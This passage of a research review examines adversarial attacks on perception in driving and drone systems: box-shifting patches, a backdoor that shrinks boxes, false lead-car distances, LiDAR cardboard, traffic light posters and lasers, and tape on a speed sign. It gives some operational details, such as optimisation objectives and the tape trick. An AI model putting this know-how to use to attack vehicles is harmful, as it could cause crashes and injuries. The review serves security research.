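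*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) presents a physical attack on Siamese trackers, which look for one given target in each new frame. Ma and colleagues counter that driving systems have to follow many objects at once and use other trackers. In *F&F Attack*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023) attack multi-object trackers by both hiding objects and creating false detections, because hiding alone has to succeed in many successive frames. In *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack against Visual Object Trackers*, Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné (2024) digitally alter video to move the single box that some newer trackers predict. None of these papers shows how a box-shifting patch affects the trackers cars usually use.

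### ControlLoc on recorded drives and a real car

Ma and colleagues designed *ControlLoc* to make the detector produce the false boxes, using the alternating losses described earlier. They tested four detectors with four trackers, including Apollo's detector and tracker. For each combination, they used ten move-in and ten move-out clips from Berkeley Deep Drive and the same number from KITTI. The patch covered 12% of the target vehicle's pixels on average.

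The attack succeeded in 628 of 640 combinations (98.1%), and the successful attacks took 2.8 frames on average. The combinations come from only 40 clips, so they are not independent trials. Eight of the 12 failures were on YOLOX. The result shows that the same approach works with several trackers, and that the attacker does not need to know their inner workings. The attacker did know every detector, so the result does not show that a patch made for one detector works on another.

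They used the same test of success as Jia and colleagues, so 98.1% is the rate at which the real car lost its track. The figure does not measure how far the false track moved or whether it reached the driving lane.

Ma and colleagues first run a short search for the part of the car's rear where a patch has the most influence. In a separate test, the attack succeeded in 85% of cases with this search and in only 20% with a random position. The 20% rate is about the same as that of their rebuilt version of the older attack. Much of the fourfold improvement over the older attack may therefore come from the position of the patch rather than from the new losses, although the two tests are not directly comparable.

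For the physical test in the 2024 version, the researchers printed two patches, one for each direction, and put them on the back of an ordinary sedan. Each patch was 29 inches (74 centimetres) square, very roughly a fifth of the car's rear. They filmed the car inside a parking structure and on its roof, then ran the videos through Apollo's detector and tracker. The test covered eight conditions, combining two light levels, two directions and the two attack goals, with five clips for each condition.

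The attacks succeeded in 31 of 40 clips, an average success rate of 77.5%. Without a patch, no clip met the test for success. Attacks worked in 17 of 20 clips on the bright roof and 14 of 20 in the dimmer structure, while move-in and move-out attacks differed by one clip. These comparisons are weak because each condition had only five clips. Four successes out of five are compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 96%. Even for all 40 clips, the range is about 62% to 88%, if the clips count as independent.

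The version published in 2025 shows the patch on a monitor, in four or five frames of an advertisement, and the average rose slightly to 79%. Ma and colleagues also varied the viewing angle in these tests. The false box has to be right for only a moment, so the attack avoids a major difficulty for patterns that hide signs, which have to work over a long approach.

### From a false track to simulated driving

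To test how a car would respond, Ma and colleagues connected Apollo to LGSVL, a driving simulator. They used the physical tests to model where the track would go after the attack, and inserted that track into Apollo rather than showing the patch to the simulated camera. The table gives the results from the 2024 version in per cent, with 20 runs in each cell.

| Light in the physical test | Speed | Move-in: needless emergency stop | Move-out: collision |
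|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 20 km/h | 100 | 70 |
| Dim | 40 km/h | 90 | 80 |
| Bright | 20 km/h | 95 | 60 |
| Bright | 40 km/h | 80 | 75 |

A needless stop occurred in 91.3% of move-in runs and a collision in 71.3% of move-out runs. Neither occurred without the false track. The average is 81.3%, but it combines outcomes of different severity. The published version reports 96.3% for needless stops and 72.5% for collisions.

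These figures probably leave out the attacks that failed in front of the real camera. In the dim parking structure, move-in attacks succeeded in 7 of 10 clips, yet 95% of the corresponding simulated runs ended in a stop. Attacks also succeeded more often in dim light than in bright light in the simulator, whereas the physical tests showed the reverse. If the simulated rates apply only to successful attacks, multiplying the physical and simulated rates gives about a 63% chance that a patch leads to a stop or collision.

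That estimate assumes that a patch would work equally well as a car drives toward it and that no other sensor would correct the track. Ma and colleagues accurately describe the procedure as having "translated perception hijacks into driving outcomes". Real cameras recorded the patch and real driving software planned the responses, but the responding car was simulated and was never exposed to the patch.

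### A fixed pattern and a changing view

Ma and colleagues used a monitor because their attack needs different images in successive frames. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, get a similar effect from a fixed pattern. As a vehicle passes a car, its camera records the car's painted surface from a changing angle. The researchers optimized the pattern so that each new view moves the detected box a little farther in the same direction.

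Their detectors combine images from six cameras and report three-dimensional boxes in metres. Let $d_k$ be the shift of the box's centre in frame $k$ along the chosen direction, and let $s$ be the desired increase from one frame to the next. The main objective, over three frames, is

$$\max \; \sum_{k=1}^{3} d_k \;-\; \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{2}(d_{k+1}-d_k-s)^2$$

The first sum rewards large shifts and the second penalizes uneven ones, with $\lambda$ as the weight. A further term keeps the box's confidence, size and orientation close to their original values. This helps prevent the attack from hiding the object instead of moving its box, which was a problem in several of the digital experiments.

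Ju and colleagues tested the method on 220 scenarios from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They used software to wrap the pattern around a model of the target car and draw it into the recorded images. For the two largest groups of scenarios, SUVs and sedans ahead and to the right, they tested each pattern on scenarios not used to optimize it. The average shifts in the three frames were 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres. The largest average for any one detector and vehicle type was 0.70 metres, in the last frame. The shift grew from each frame to the next in 70.8% of cases, compared with the one in six expected by chance.

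These shifts are much slower than those in the example above. If the frames are the annotated ones in nuScenes, which are half a second apart, the average box moves sideways at about 0.4 metres per second. That looks more like a driver drifting out of a lane than a sudden jump, so the software is probably more likely to treat it as real movement.

Given the shifted boxes, two different sets of tracking, prediction and planning software braked hard (at least 3 metres per second squared) in 55.3% and 62.2% of cases. The higher figure of 87.5% comes from tests in which Ju and colleagues optimized and tested the pattern on the same scenarios. It is the rate for seven of the eight scenarios with a van in one particular position. The rate over all 100 scenarios in these tests was 75%.

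Not all of the braking was necessarily due to the shift. Ju and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using the detector BEVDet:

| Version | Shift in the last frame | Hard braking, first software | Hard braking, second software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.68 m | 57.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the reward for large shifts | 0.12 m | 15.8% | 23.3% |
| Without the penalty for uneven shifts | 0.51 m | 26.7% | 41.7% |
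| Without random variation during optimization | 0.43 m | 46.7% | 48.3% |

With almost no shift, the software still braked hard in about a fifth of cases, so the attack explains most of the braking, but perhaps not all of it. The third row suggests that steady motion matters as well as distance. Removing the penalty reduced the shift by a quarter, but reduced the rate of hard braking by 54% with the first software and 36% with the second. In the last row, however, a smaller and less steady shift caused more braking.

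The pattern's effect depended strongly on the detector. A pattern made for one detector moved another detector's box by at most 0.13 metres in the last frame, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 metres on its own detector. It transferred better between vehicle types, with shifts of about 0.35 metres when the researchers fitted a sedan's pattern to an SUV or the reverse. Ju and colleagues tested the pattern only digitally and never painted or printed it on a real car. The images came from recorded drives, so braking did not change what the cameras saw.

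### Cardboard beside a parked car

Attacks can also move boxes in systems that detect objects with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed pieces of cardboard near a parked car. The laser points from the cardboard changed the car's apparent shape, so the detector shifted the car's box, usually by less than a metre, and sometimes turned it to face the opposite way.

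Lou and colleagues attacked the software that predicts other vehicles' paths from their positions and headings in the last five frames. They found that the newest frame affects the prediction most. In one predictor, the parked car's predicted path was on average 6.3 metres from the approaching vehicle's planned path without an error. An error in the oldest frame reduced this distance to 5.9 metres, and an error in the newest reduced it to 3.9.

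They could therefore concentrate on the moment the vehicle reaches one chosen point on the road. Their program first samples positions for the cardboard and records how each changes the box. It then searches for the box errors that, averaged over several speeds, make the parked car seem about to drive into the vehicle's path. Finally, it looks for cardboard positions that produce those errors. The attacker must know the victim's detection, tracking and prediction software and record LiDAR data at the site beforehand.

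In the first set of tests, Lou and colleagues added simulated laser points to 100 recorded scenes from nuScenes. The highest "collision rate", which measures how often the parked car's predicted path crossed the other vehicle's planned path, was 63%. No vehicles collided, even in simulation. In a test that allowed fewer trial positions, the planner changed to sudden braking, acceleration or a lane change in more than half of 400 planned paths.

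In the second set of tests, which used real objects, Lou and colleagues mounted two A3-sized pieces of cardboard on tripods beside a parked Tesla and drove past in a test car with a LiDAR on its roof. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the planned path by more than 1 metre on average. With the parked car on the left, the attack succeeded in 5 of 5 trials at 5 kilometres per hour and 4 of 5 at 10. With the parked car on the right, it succeeded in 4 of 5 trials at the lower speed and 5 of 5 at the higher. Randomly placed cardboard failed in all ten trials, so clutter near a parked car does not by itself explain the result.

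Small changes in position made the attack much less reliable. In the left-side test at 5 kilometres per hour, moving each piece of cardboard by 0.1 metres lowered the number of successes from 5 to 3, and moving it by 0.3 metres lowered it to 1. The attack succeeded in 2 of 5 trials when the test car drove 1 metre farther to the left, and in 3 of 5 when it drove 1 metre farther to the right. Turning the cardboard by up to 30 degrees did not change the success rate.

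The cardboard, the parked car and the laser measurements were real, but the driving response was again calculated. Lou and colleagues recorded the data during the drive and ran it through the driving software afterwards. The "emergency brake" was a change in the planned path, and the test car did not brake in response to the false prediction.

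## Shrunken boxes and false distances

A single camera does not measure distance, so many systems infer it from the size of an object's box. An attack that shrinks the box therefore makes the object seem farther away. This error matters most for machines that follow something, such as a car on adaptive cruise control or a drone that films a person.

### From box height to metres

In the simplest model of a camera, an object's height in the image is proportional to its real height and inversely proportional to its distance. Solving for the distance gives

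$$d=\frac{f\,H}{h}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, $H$ is the object's real height in metres and $h$ is the height of its box in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres high and 35 metres away has a box about 43 pixels high.

The camera cannot measure $H$ either, so the software has to assume a typical height or learn the relation from examples with known distances. If it looks up the height by class, a relabeling attack also changes the estimated distance. If the detector labels a 1.5-metre-tall car as a truck, and the software assumes trucks are 3 metres tall, the car would seem twice as far away as it is.

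Suppose an attack removes 34% of the box's area but keeps its shape. The height is multiplied by the square root of the remaining area, $\sqrt{0.66}=0.81$, so the box is 19% shorter. The estimated distance is divided by 0.81, which makes it 23% larger. The car at 35 metres now seems to be at 43 metres, because its box lost 8 pixels of height. At 10 metres the same car has a box 150 pixels high, and losing 8 pixels would add only about 0.6 metres.

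Standard accuracy tests would miss this error because the smaller box, which lies entirely inside the true one, still has an IoU of 0.66 with it.

### An error planted in the training labels

*ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) produced such an error with a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone alters part of a network's training data so that the trained network behaves normally until a chosen mark, the trigger, appears in the image.

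The group used KITTI driving images of cars between 10 and 60 metres away. They fitted the camera formula with two learned constants, $d=k/h+c$. For each car they poisoned, they used the fitted curve to find the box height of a car 5 metres farther away, and shrank the labelled box to that height without changing its proportions. They then pasted a picture of a Poké Ball onto the car as the trigger.

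Ignoring the constant $c$, an error of 5 metres requires cutting the box's height by a third at 10 metres but by only 8% at 60 metres. The altered labels on distant cars are therefore hard to spot by eye, whereas a backdoor that deletes or relabels objects leaves obviously wrong labels in the data.

Shahzad and colleagues trained 54 poisoned detectors, using six versions of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 and nine shares of poisoned cars. When they poisoned 4% of the eligible cars (about 590 of 14,800), the medium-sized YOLOv9 produced a shrunken box in 96% of the test cases that counted. Larger networks learned the backdoor more easily. With 1% of the cars poisoned, the success rate was about 31% for the smallest YOLOv10 and 87% for the medium one.

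To measure the effect on distance estimates, Shahzad and colleagues passed the boxes to DECADE, a small network that estimates each object's distance from features of its box. The mean error rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres. The higher figure seems to come from a detector trained with 50% of the cars poisoned, not 4%, but they found errors of about 5 metres or more wherever the success rate reached 95%.

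The success rate is probably too high for nearby cars. The test included a detection only if its IoU with the shrunken label was at least 0.6. By the camera formula, an unshrunken box falls below that threshold when the car is closer than about 17 metres, so the test discarded many of the attack's failures at short range. The distance errors are better evidence because they show the consequence directly.

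The claim that the backdoor escapes standard benchmarks holds for images without the trigger, where the detectors worked almost normally. On images with the trigger, the accuracy score stayed high partly because the researchers compared the shrunken boxes with equally shrunken labels. A tester with correct labels for those images would see a lower score at strict IoU thresholds, but at a threshold of 0.5, only the boxes of cars within about 12 metres would count as errors.

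An adversarial pattern exploits a weakness in an honestly trained network, whereas a backdoor is planted during training. The backdoor's trigger can be any picture, because the network has learned to respond to it. The attacker therefore doesn't have to compute a pattern, but does need to get into the training data or persuade someone to download a detector the attacker has trained. Retraining with clean labels removes a backdoor but leaves the network open to adversarial patterns. A network trained on other data should ignore the Poké Ball trigger.

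Shahzad and colleagues pasted the trigger in digitally and did not feed the false distances to a vehicle, even in simulation. They infer that collision warnings would come late or not at all. The delay would depend on the form of the error. Many warning systems use the time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed. If a car approaches another at 10 metres per second, overestimating the distance by a constant 5 metres delays the warning by half a second. But if every box were 19% too short, the distance and the closing speed calculated from it would both be 23% too high, and their ratio would still be correct. Such an error would be more dangerous in a system that keeps a set distance.

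### A lead car that seems farther away

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed chosen by the driver and slows down to keep a safe distance from the car ahead (the lead car). Most published attacks on it target OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people can install in ordinary cars. OpenPilot's network outputs the lead car's distance directly from the image, along with a confidence score, so these attacks falsify the distance without shrinking a box.

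Guo, Dipalma and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Attack on DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, a workshop paper from 2021, worked out when OpenPilot accelerates. Below its set speed, it does so in two cases: if the confidence in a lead car falls below 0.5, or if the lead car's reported distance exceeds the safe distance by a margin of about a quarter of the reported distance. When both cars travel at the same speed $v$, in metres per second, the safe distance is

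$$d_{\text{safe}}=1.8\,v+4$$

At 30 miles per hour this is 28 metres. OpenPilot would accelerate once the reported distance passed 37.5 metres, an error of a little over 9 metres. A system that estimated distance from boxes and followed the same rule would accelerate only if the box were at least 25% too short, so the 34% loss of area in the earlier example would not quite be enough.

The researchers designed a pattern for the back of a truck to both lower the confidence and raise the estimated distance. They tested it in the driving simulator CARLA, with the truck slowing from 40 miles per hour. Without the pattern, the OpenPilot car stopped about 4 metres behind the truck. With it, the car began to accelerate after 19.5 seconds and hit the truck after 26.6 seconds.

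That run shows why they used both goals. In this system, hiding the lead car produces stronger acceleration than raising its distance alone, because the planner limits acceleration whenever it has a lead car to follow. The false distance keeps the attack going when the lead car reappears. For about two seconds, changes in light and background restored the detection confidence and the following car began to slow, but it did not brake hard because the estimated distance was still far too large.

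*Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Guo, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the attack. Drivers might well notice such a pattern, though. When another group showed 30 people an image of it, 80% said they would take over the driving.

In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), that group, Zhou, Chen and colleagues, changed the camera images inside the car instead. Their program finds the lead car's box in each image and makes faint changes to the pixels within it, so that the predicted distance grows. It uses the box only to limit where it makes those changes. The researchers say that shrinking the box or lowering the lead car's detection probability would not change OpenPilot's behaviour. The claim about probability is hard to reconcile with the 0.5 threshold that Guo and colleagues described,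 although the two groups used different versions of the software.

The errors also differ from those of a shrunken box. On 200 recorded highway videos, the attack added an average of 18.7 metres when the lead car was within 20 metres, but only 3.7 metres when it was more than 80 metres away. A box that shrank by a fixed proportion would produce larger errors for more distant cars. The attack probably has more effect on near cars because they give it more pixels to work with.

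The attack's main limitation is the access it requires. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole system and can intercept and change live camera images, for example through a malicious software update, which is how they installed the attack in their experiments. Someone with that much access might also be able to command the car to accelerate. They tested this too, and with emergency braking active, the best of these direct attacks caused a collision in 34.5% of runs, compared with 82.6% for the false distance. The false distance worked more often because an emergency brake that uses the same camera receives the same false distance.

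### What emergency braking changes

The 82.6% comes from 1,000 simulated runs in which a car at 60 miles per hour approached a slower one. The simulation included a driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds and a limit on acceleration commands. Without these safeguards, the attack caused a collision in every run. Making the same changes at random moments caused collisions in only 3.5% of runs, because a false distance does little harm unless the car is already near the one ahead and gaining on it.

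Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, studied the same question with a newer version of OpenPilot and a different simulator. (This is not the *ShapeShifter* group, but it shares members with Zhou and colleagues' group.) They falsified the distance directly instead of attacking the image. The error ranged from 10 to 38 metres and was largest at close range. The table compares the percentage of runs that ended in an accident.

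| Safeguards | Zhou and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Driver and command limits | 82.6 | 55.0 |
| The same, plus emergency braking that uses the false data | 82.6 | 49.2 |
| The same, plus emergency braking with its own sensor | 48.7 | 0 |

Each figure in the last column is based on 120 runs. Without any attack, 12 of 120 runs ended in an accident, ten of them in a scenario where the lead car braked suddenly. The false distance therefore caused most of the accidents in the first row, but OpenPilot was not safe even without an attack.

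Both studies found that emergency braking helps little if it uses the false distance and much more if it has its own sensor, but they disagree on how much more. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, the independent brake always activated but often too late, which they attribute to the attack changing the car's speed gradually. Their first braking stage began earlier at a given speed than Chen and colleagues' did, so the brake's timing rule does not explain the difference in results. The speeds, traffic scenarios and simulators also differed, so neither 0% nor 48.7% is a reliable estimate for a production car.

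Zhou and colleagues then tested a real Lexus running OpenPilot. On the road, they fed the altered images to a second copy of the network, which did not control the car. This copy overestimated distances by 15.3 metres on average. For a complete test, they built a dummy car from plastic pipe, put a photograph of a car's rear on it and moved it with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus followed the dummy at about 5 miles per hour without the attack, but hit it during the attack even though emergency braking was on. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the impact, less than the reaction time in the simulations.

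### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

A drone that follows a person often relies only on the size of the box around that person to keep its distance. The user selects the person on a screen, a tracker finds the same person in each new image, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer.

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *FlyTrap* with a patterned umbrella. When the person being followed opens it and points it at the drone, the tracker draws a small box around part of the umbrella.

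The camera formula predicts where the drone will stop. Let $s_p$ be the person's height, $s_u$ the umbrella's and $d_0$ the starting distance. The drone's target is the height of the person's box at the start:

$$h_0=\frac{f\,s_p}{d_0}$$

At a later distance $d$, the umbrella is $f s_u/d$ pixels high in the image. If the false box covers a fraction $r$ of that height, the drone stops once

$$\frac{r\,f\,s_u}{d}=\frac{f\,s_p}{d_0},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac{s_u}{s_p}\;r\;d_0$$

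The final distance is the umbrella-to-person size ratio, times the shrink factor, times the starting distance. If the umbrella is 1.2 metres across, the person is 1.7 metres tall and the drone starts 12 metres away, a false box half as high as the umbrella makes the drone stop at 0.71 × 0.5 × 12, or about 4.2 metres.

The shrink factor in this derivation is a ratio of lengths, but Xie and colleagues also define it as a ratio of areas. The difference is large, because a box with half the umbrella's area has 0.71 times the umbrella's height, so the drone would stop at 6 metres.

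Shrinking the box by a fixed factor is not enough to cause a crash, because bringing this drone from 12 metres to 0.5 would require a box only 6% of the umbrella's height. The researchers therefore simulated the umbrella at decreasing distances and optimized one pattern to produce a small box at all of them. The resulting pattern is nested, and the tracker locks onto smaller parts of it as the camera gets close enough to resolve them. If the box's share of the umbrella falls in proportion to the distance, the box's height in pixels stays the same and the drone never receives the signal to stop.

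### Carried drones and flown drones

The group first tested the patterns on recorded aerial video with four trackers they knew fully. They scored each pattern by the share of frames with a small, confident box on the umbrella, averaged over a range of size and confidence limits. Patterns optimized for the approach scored 53.6% on average, compared with 33.9% for patterns without that optimization and 36.0% for a simple photograph of the person.

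In their next experiment, which they call closed-loop, Xie and colleagues had someone carry the drone rather than fly it, for safety. The person walked towards the umbrella until the tracker's box had returned to its original size. They did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres for each of six combinations of tracker and pattern. Both patterns optimized for the approach brought the drone within 0.5 metres in all seven trials, and the four others never did. The group also reports 100% success at getting the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but some of the trials started inside that range.

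The only real flights used three commercial drones whose software the group did not know. Each drone made ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

The paper counts the last column as crashes, although in its demonstration with the HoverAir the person hit the drone with the umbrella once it was within reach. Ten flights give only a rough rate, since six successes are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten repeated tests, so covering the person does not explain the result.

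Xie and colleagues suspect that the DJI Mini checks the tracker's state and the two small drones don't. The drones' starting distance may matter just as much. With the umbrella in the example, a drone that starts at 2 metres comes within 0.5 metres if the box shrinks to 35% of the umbrella's height. For the DJI Mini to come that close, the box would have to shrink to 6%.

Recorded video can show how far the box shrinks at each distance, but not whether the drone moves in response, because the next frame is the same whatever the tracker reports. A real drone might reject the sudden change in size, lose the target as it tilts and accelerates, or stop when its obstacle sensor is triggered. A flight also shows how quickly the error takes effect. In one flight, the DJI Mini was moving forwards at 5 metres per second and descending at 2.5 while its tracker followed a small patch of the umbrella.

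The video scores also poorly predicted results on the commercial drones. Only one umbrella worked on them, and it drew in all three. Its pattern, made for the tracker MixFormer without the approach simulation, looks somewhat like a standing person. On recorded video, it had averaged only 18.2% against other trackers.

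## Road tests on traffic lights and commercial sign readers

For cars, as for drones, a test of one component may not predict how the finished product behaves. Systems that read traffic lights and signs combine a detector with maps, several cameras or a memory, and each of these changes which attacks can work. Researchers have made an automated car run a red light and a production car accelerate after misreading a speed limit. But in a test of four commercial sign readers, nearly all the attacks failed. Those attacks tried to hide signs rather than change their labels.

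### A poster below a traffic light

Pavlitska and colleagues, whose loss for traffic lights appeared earlier, chose relabeling because they considered the other attacks unrealistic. A car with a stored map of traffic lights can detect that a light is missing or that one has appeared where the map has none. The map doesn't help when the detector reports the wrong colour for a light in the right place.

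The attacker knows the detector completely. The poster looks like the ones people often attach to traffic light poles, and it stays in place while the light changes.

Pavlitska and colleagues first tested the posters digitally on four collections of street photographs, which distinguish between 4 and 20 classes of traffic light. The collection with the fewest classes was the easiest to attack. In two others, the detector missed some lights and sometimes reported new ones on the poster itself. A poster designed to turn red arrows green also made the detector misread other green arrows, because the symbols look alike. The paper gives example images of these results but no success rates, so it is unclear how often a red light was detected as green.

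The researchers next photographed the mobile construction-site light outdoors from 2 to 10 metres away, with posters 45, 60 and 75 centimetres square. The smallest poster failed to stop the detector from reporting red as the distance grew, while the two larger ones performed about equally well. The useful range of the test was narrow because the detector found the light reliably only from more than 6 metres away. At closer range, the light appeared much larger than the lights in the detector's training images.

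For the road test, the group used an automated Audi Q5 on a closed site in Karlsruhe. The car ran ATLAS, the traffic light system that Polley, Polley and colleagues (2025) presented in *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights*. Some of the group had also worked on ATLAS, so the attackers had inside knowledge of the system. ATLAS runs one detector on images from a front camera with a medium field of view, and another on images that alternate between a wide-angle and a telephoto camera. It compares the detections with a detailed map and with earlier frames, determines which lights apply to the car, and outputs one colour for the driving decision.

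The researchers computed new posters from photographs of three traffic lights on the site. As they had largely expected, the map defeated hiding and creation attacks, because ATLAS discarded lights that did not fit the map and treated a missing light as one in an unknown state. The success of relabeling depended on the weather. Under an overcast sky, the posters sometimes changed the detected colour from red to green. Under a bright, clear sky, they lowered the confidence slightly but never changed the detected colour. The largest poster, 80 centimetres square, worked best.

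The effect also changed as the car, which was driving itself, came closer to the light:

| Distance to the light | Colour that ATLAS reported | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Green | Kept its speed |
| Below 7 m | Rapidly alternating red and green | Alternated between keeping its speed and braking fully |
| Below 2 m | Red | Stopped past the stop line, in the intersection |

The correct answer came back too late to be of much use. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 4.3 metres to stop, so if it detects a steady red only from 2 metres away, it stops more than 2 metres past the light. The alternation is also dangerous, because a driver behind has no reason to expect a car to brake hard, continue and brake hard again.

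Pavlitska and colleagues don't say how many runs they made, so we don't know how often all this happened. The distances are also unclear, because their description of the test puts the light 1 to 7 metres away, a range that excludes a "medium" distance beyond 7 metres. The trial shows that a poster can make an automated car pass a red light in favourable conditions, but it can't be used to estimate the risk.

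At intersections where two or more lights applied to the car, a poster under one of them failed because ATLAS used the unaffected light and chose the correct manoeuvre. The paper reports no trial with posters under every light. It also concentrates on turning red into green. If ATLAS defaults to red when the detected colours conflict, the opposite attack could stop the car with one poster.

As with the mobile light, the reported green light may have come from the poster rather than the lamp. The posters computed for the site looked more like traffic lights than those computed for the photographs, and ATLAS accepts a box that lies slightly off the mapped position. The car would behave the same way in either case, but a stricter limit on position could stop a false light on the poster and would not stop an attack that changes the real lamp's label.

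### Lasers aimed at cameras and lamps

Other researchers have used lasers instead of print to change the reported colour. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, aimed a laser at the car's camera. Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks*, aimed one at the traffic light. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent.

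| Test | Red read as green | Green read as red | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, simulated | 18.2 | 34.4 | Lights in street photographs |
| Yan and colleagues, stationary | 20.5 | 53.9 | Placements of a test light, averaged over five cameras and two recognition systems |
| Yan and colleagues, moving car | 42.1 | 18.0 | Trials with a laser aimed by hand from the roadside |
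| Bhupathiraju and colleagues, moving camera | 86 | 100 | Video frames, indoors |

The best-known figures from *Rolling Colors*, 30% and 86.25%, are for the most vulnerable of the five cameras, a model that the researchers believe Tesla used. The 53.9% in the second row is the average of their tabulated results, but their text gives 44.95%.

In the stationary tests, attempts to make a red light read as green more often left the system detecting no light at all. With Baidu Apollo's recognition software, 20.3% of attempts produced a green light and 32.7% left no detected light. With the other system, the figures were 20.8% and 48.0%. Reading red as green is the more dangerous error, because a car with a map could respond cautiously to many of the missed lights.

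On the moving car, red-to-green attacks succeeded in 16 of 38 trials and green-to-red attacks in 9 of 50. In the stationary tests, green-to-red attacks had succeeded more often. The difference between the moving-car success rates is too large to confidently attribute to chance, and Yan and colleagues do not explain it.

Aiming the laser was a large part of the difficulty. The attack succeeded in 23 of 27 trials when the laser was inside the moving vehicle and could hit the camera continuously. It succeeded in only 25 of 88 trials from the roadside, 40 to 80 metres away, although the vehicle never went faster than 20 kilometres per hour. Even in the two best runs with the laser on board, the false colour lasted only a little over a second at a time.

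Yan and colleagues tested how the false colour would affect driving in the LGSVL simulator, not on the real vehicle. They replayed their best results as the colour of a virtual traffic light, and Apollo began to brake or move within half a second of a change. In some cases Apollo ran the red light and hit other traffic, or stopped in the middle of the intersection. Because these runs used the best results, they show what a successful attack could do but not how often that would happen.

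The 86% and 100% in the last row come from a much easier test. Bhupathiraju and colleagues moved a camera from 20 metres to 5 metres from the light at 2.6 kilometres per hour, which takes about 21 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers that distance in just over one second. Their software also only had to classify the state of the light, not find it in the scene. Lu and colleagues had found the same weakness in the early evidence on stop signs.

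The high rates also apply to only one of the three classifiers. In Bhupathiraju and colleagues' table of stationary results, the classifier from the driving software Autoware never read a red light as green, although it did read green as red. All the tests used a traffic light with an incandescent bulb, because the attack depends on the reflector behind the bulb. The researchers give no results for LED lights and left outdoor tests to future work.

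### A limit of 35 that a Tesla read as 85

Traffic light tests have so far used research vehicles or open-source software, but sign readers have been tested in cars sold to the public. In February 2020, the security company McAfee published tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which read speed limit signs with a Mobileye camera system.

The researchers first used their own classifier and a webcam to design stickers that made the classifier read a speed limit of 35 miles per hour as 45. When they tried stickers on a sign in front of the Tesla, its display showed 85. They then removed stickers to find out how few were needed. One strip of black tape, about 5 centimetres long, that lengthened the middle bar of the 3 was enough to make the car read 85. Many people who saw the sign did not notice the change.

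This was relabeling in a commercial product: the camera found a real sign but reported a different speed limit. The final alteration was hardly a computed pattern, because a 3 with a longer middle bar already looks a little like an 8. The result fits the experiments in which making a detector read a 40 as a 60 was much easier than making it see a sign on a blank sheet. It is only weak evidence that patterns optimized against a public detector will work on a commercial one.

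The misreading could affect the car's speed through its cruise control. In the first version of the feature, tapping the lever twice set the cruising speed to the limit that the car had read. In McAfee's demonstration, the car began to accelerate towards 85, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. The attack therefore needed a particular software version and an action by the driver, who could also see the number on the display. Fortune (2020) reported that McAfee did not consider the problem a serious risk to motorists, and McAfee's own account describes the work as "highly academic at this time".

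McAfee had informed Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. Neither announced plans to correct the existing system. Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera handled such signs, and in what it called very limited testing, McAfee could not reproduce the error on a 2020 vehicle with the latest version. According to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, Tesla stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. The older cars remained unchanged, and McAfee said a sizeable number of them were still on the road at the time of the report.

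Jia and colleagues, who made YOLOv5 read the 40 sign as a 60, also tested two of their other printed signs on a new 2021-model car. One was meant to hide the 40, and the other was meant to make the sign reader report any limit other than 40. The car recognised only speed limit signs, and displayed the limit after it had passed them.

The car did not display the correct limit for either sign, so the test can't be used as evidence for relabeling. The second sign may have produced a wrong label that the car then rejected, or no detection at all. A 60 on the display would have shown relabeling, but Jia and colleagues report no trial of their 40-to-60 sign on the car. They also don't say how many times they drove past.

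### Thirty attempts on four cars

A few trials on one product can't show whether attacks work on commercial cars in general. In their 2023 survey, Pavlitska and colleagues describe one earlier attempt, a 2019 project in which researchers drove past printed speed limit signs with altered surfaces. But most of the research listed in the survey is on academic models.

In their study of commercial sign readers, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on four commercial cars. Of 30 combinations of attack and target, 2 succeeded (6.67%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the attacks' original papers. An attack could work in every trial against a particular function of one system and still fail against the others.

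All 30 combinations involved attacks that hide signs. The researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), announced that stickers could make sign readers see nonexistent signs or miss real ones, but the tests on commercial cars covered only missed signs. The 6.67% is therefore not an estimate for relabeling or creation attacks, whose rates are likely to be different.

Thirty combinations are also a small sample. If they were independent draws from all possible pairs of attack and car, a result of 2 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 22%. They aren't independent, since the same cars and attacks recur, but even the upper end of that range is far below 51.6%.

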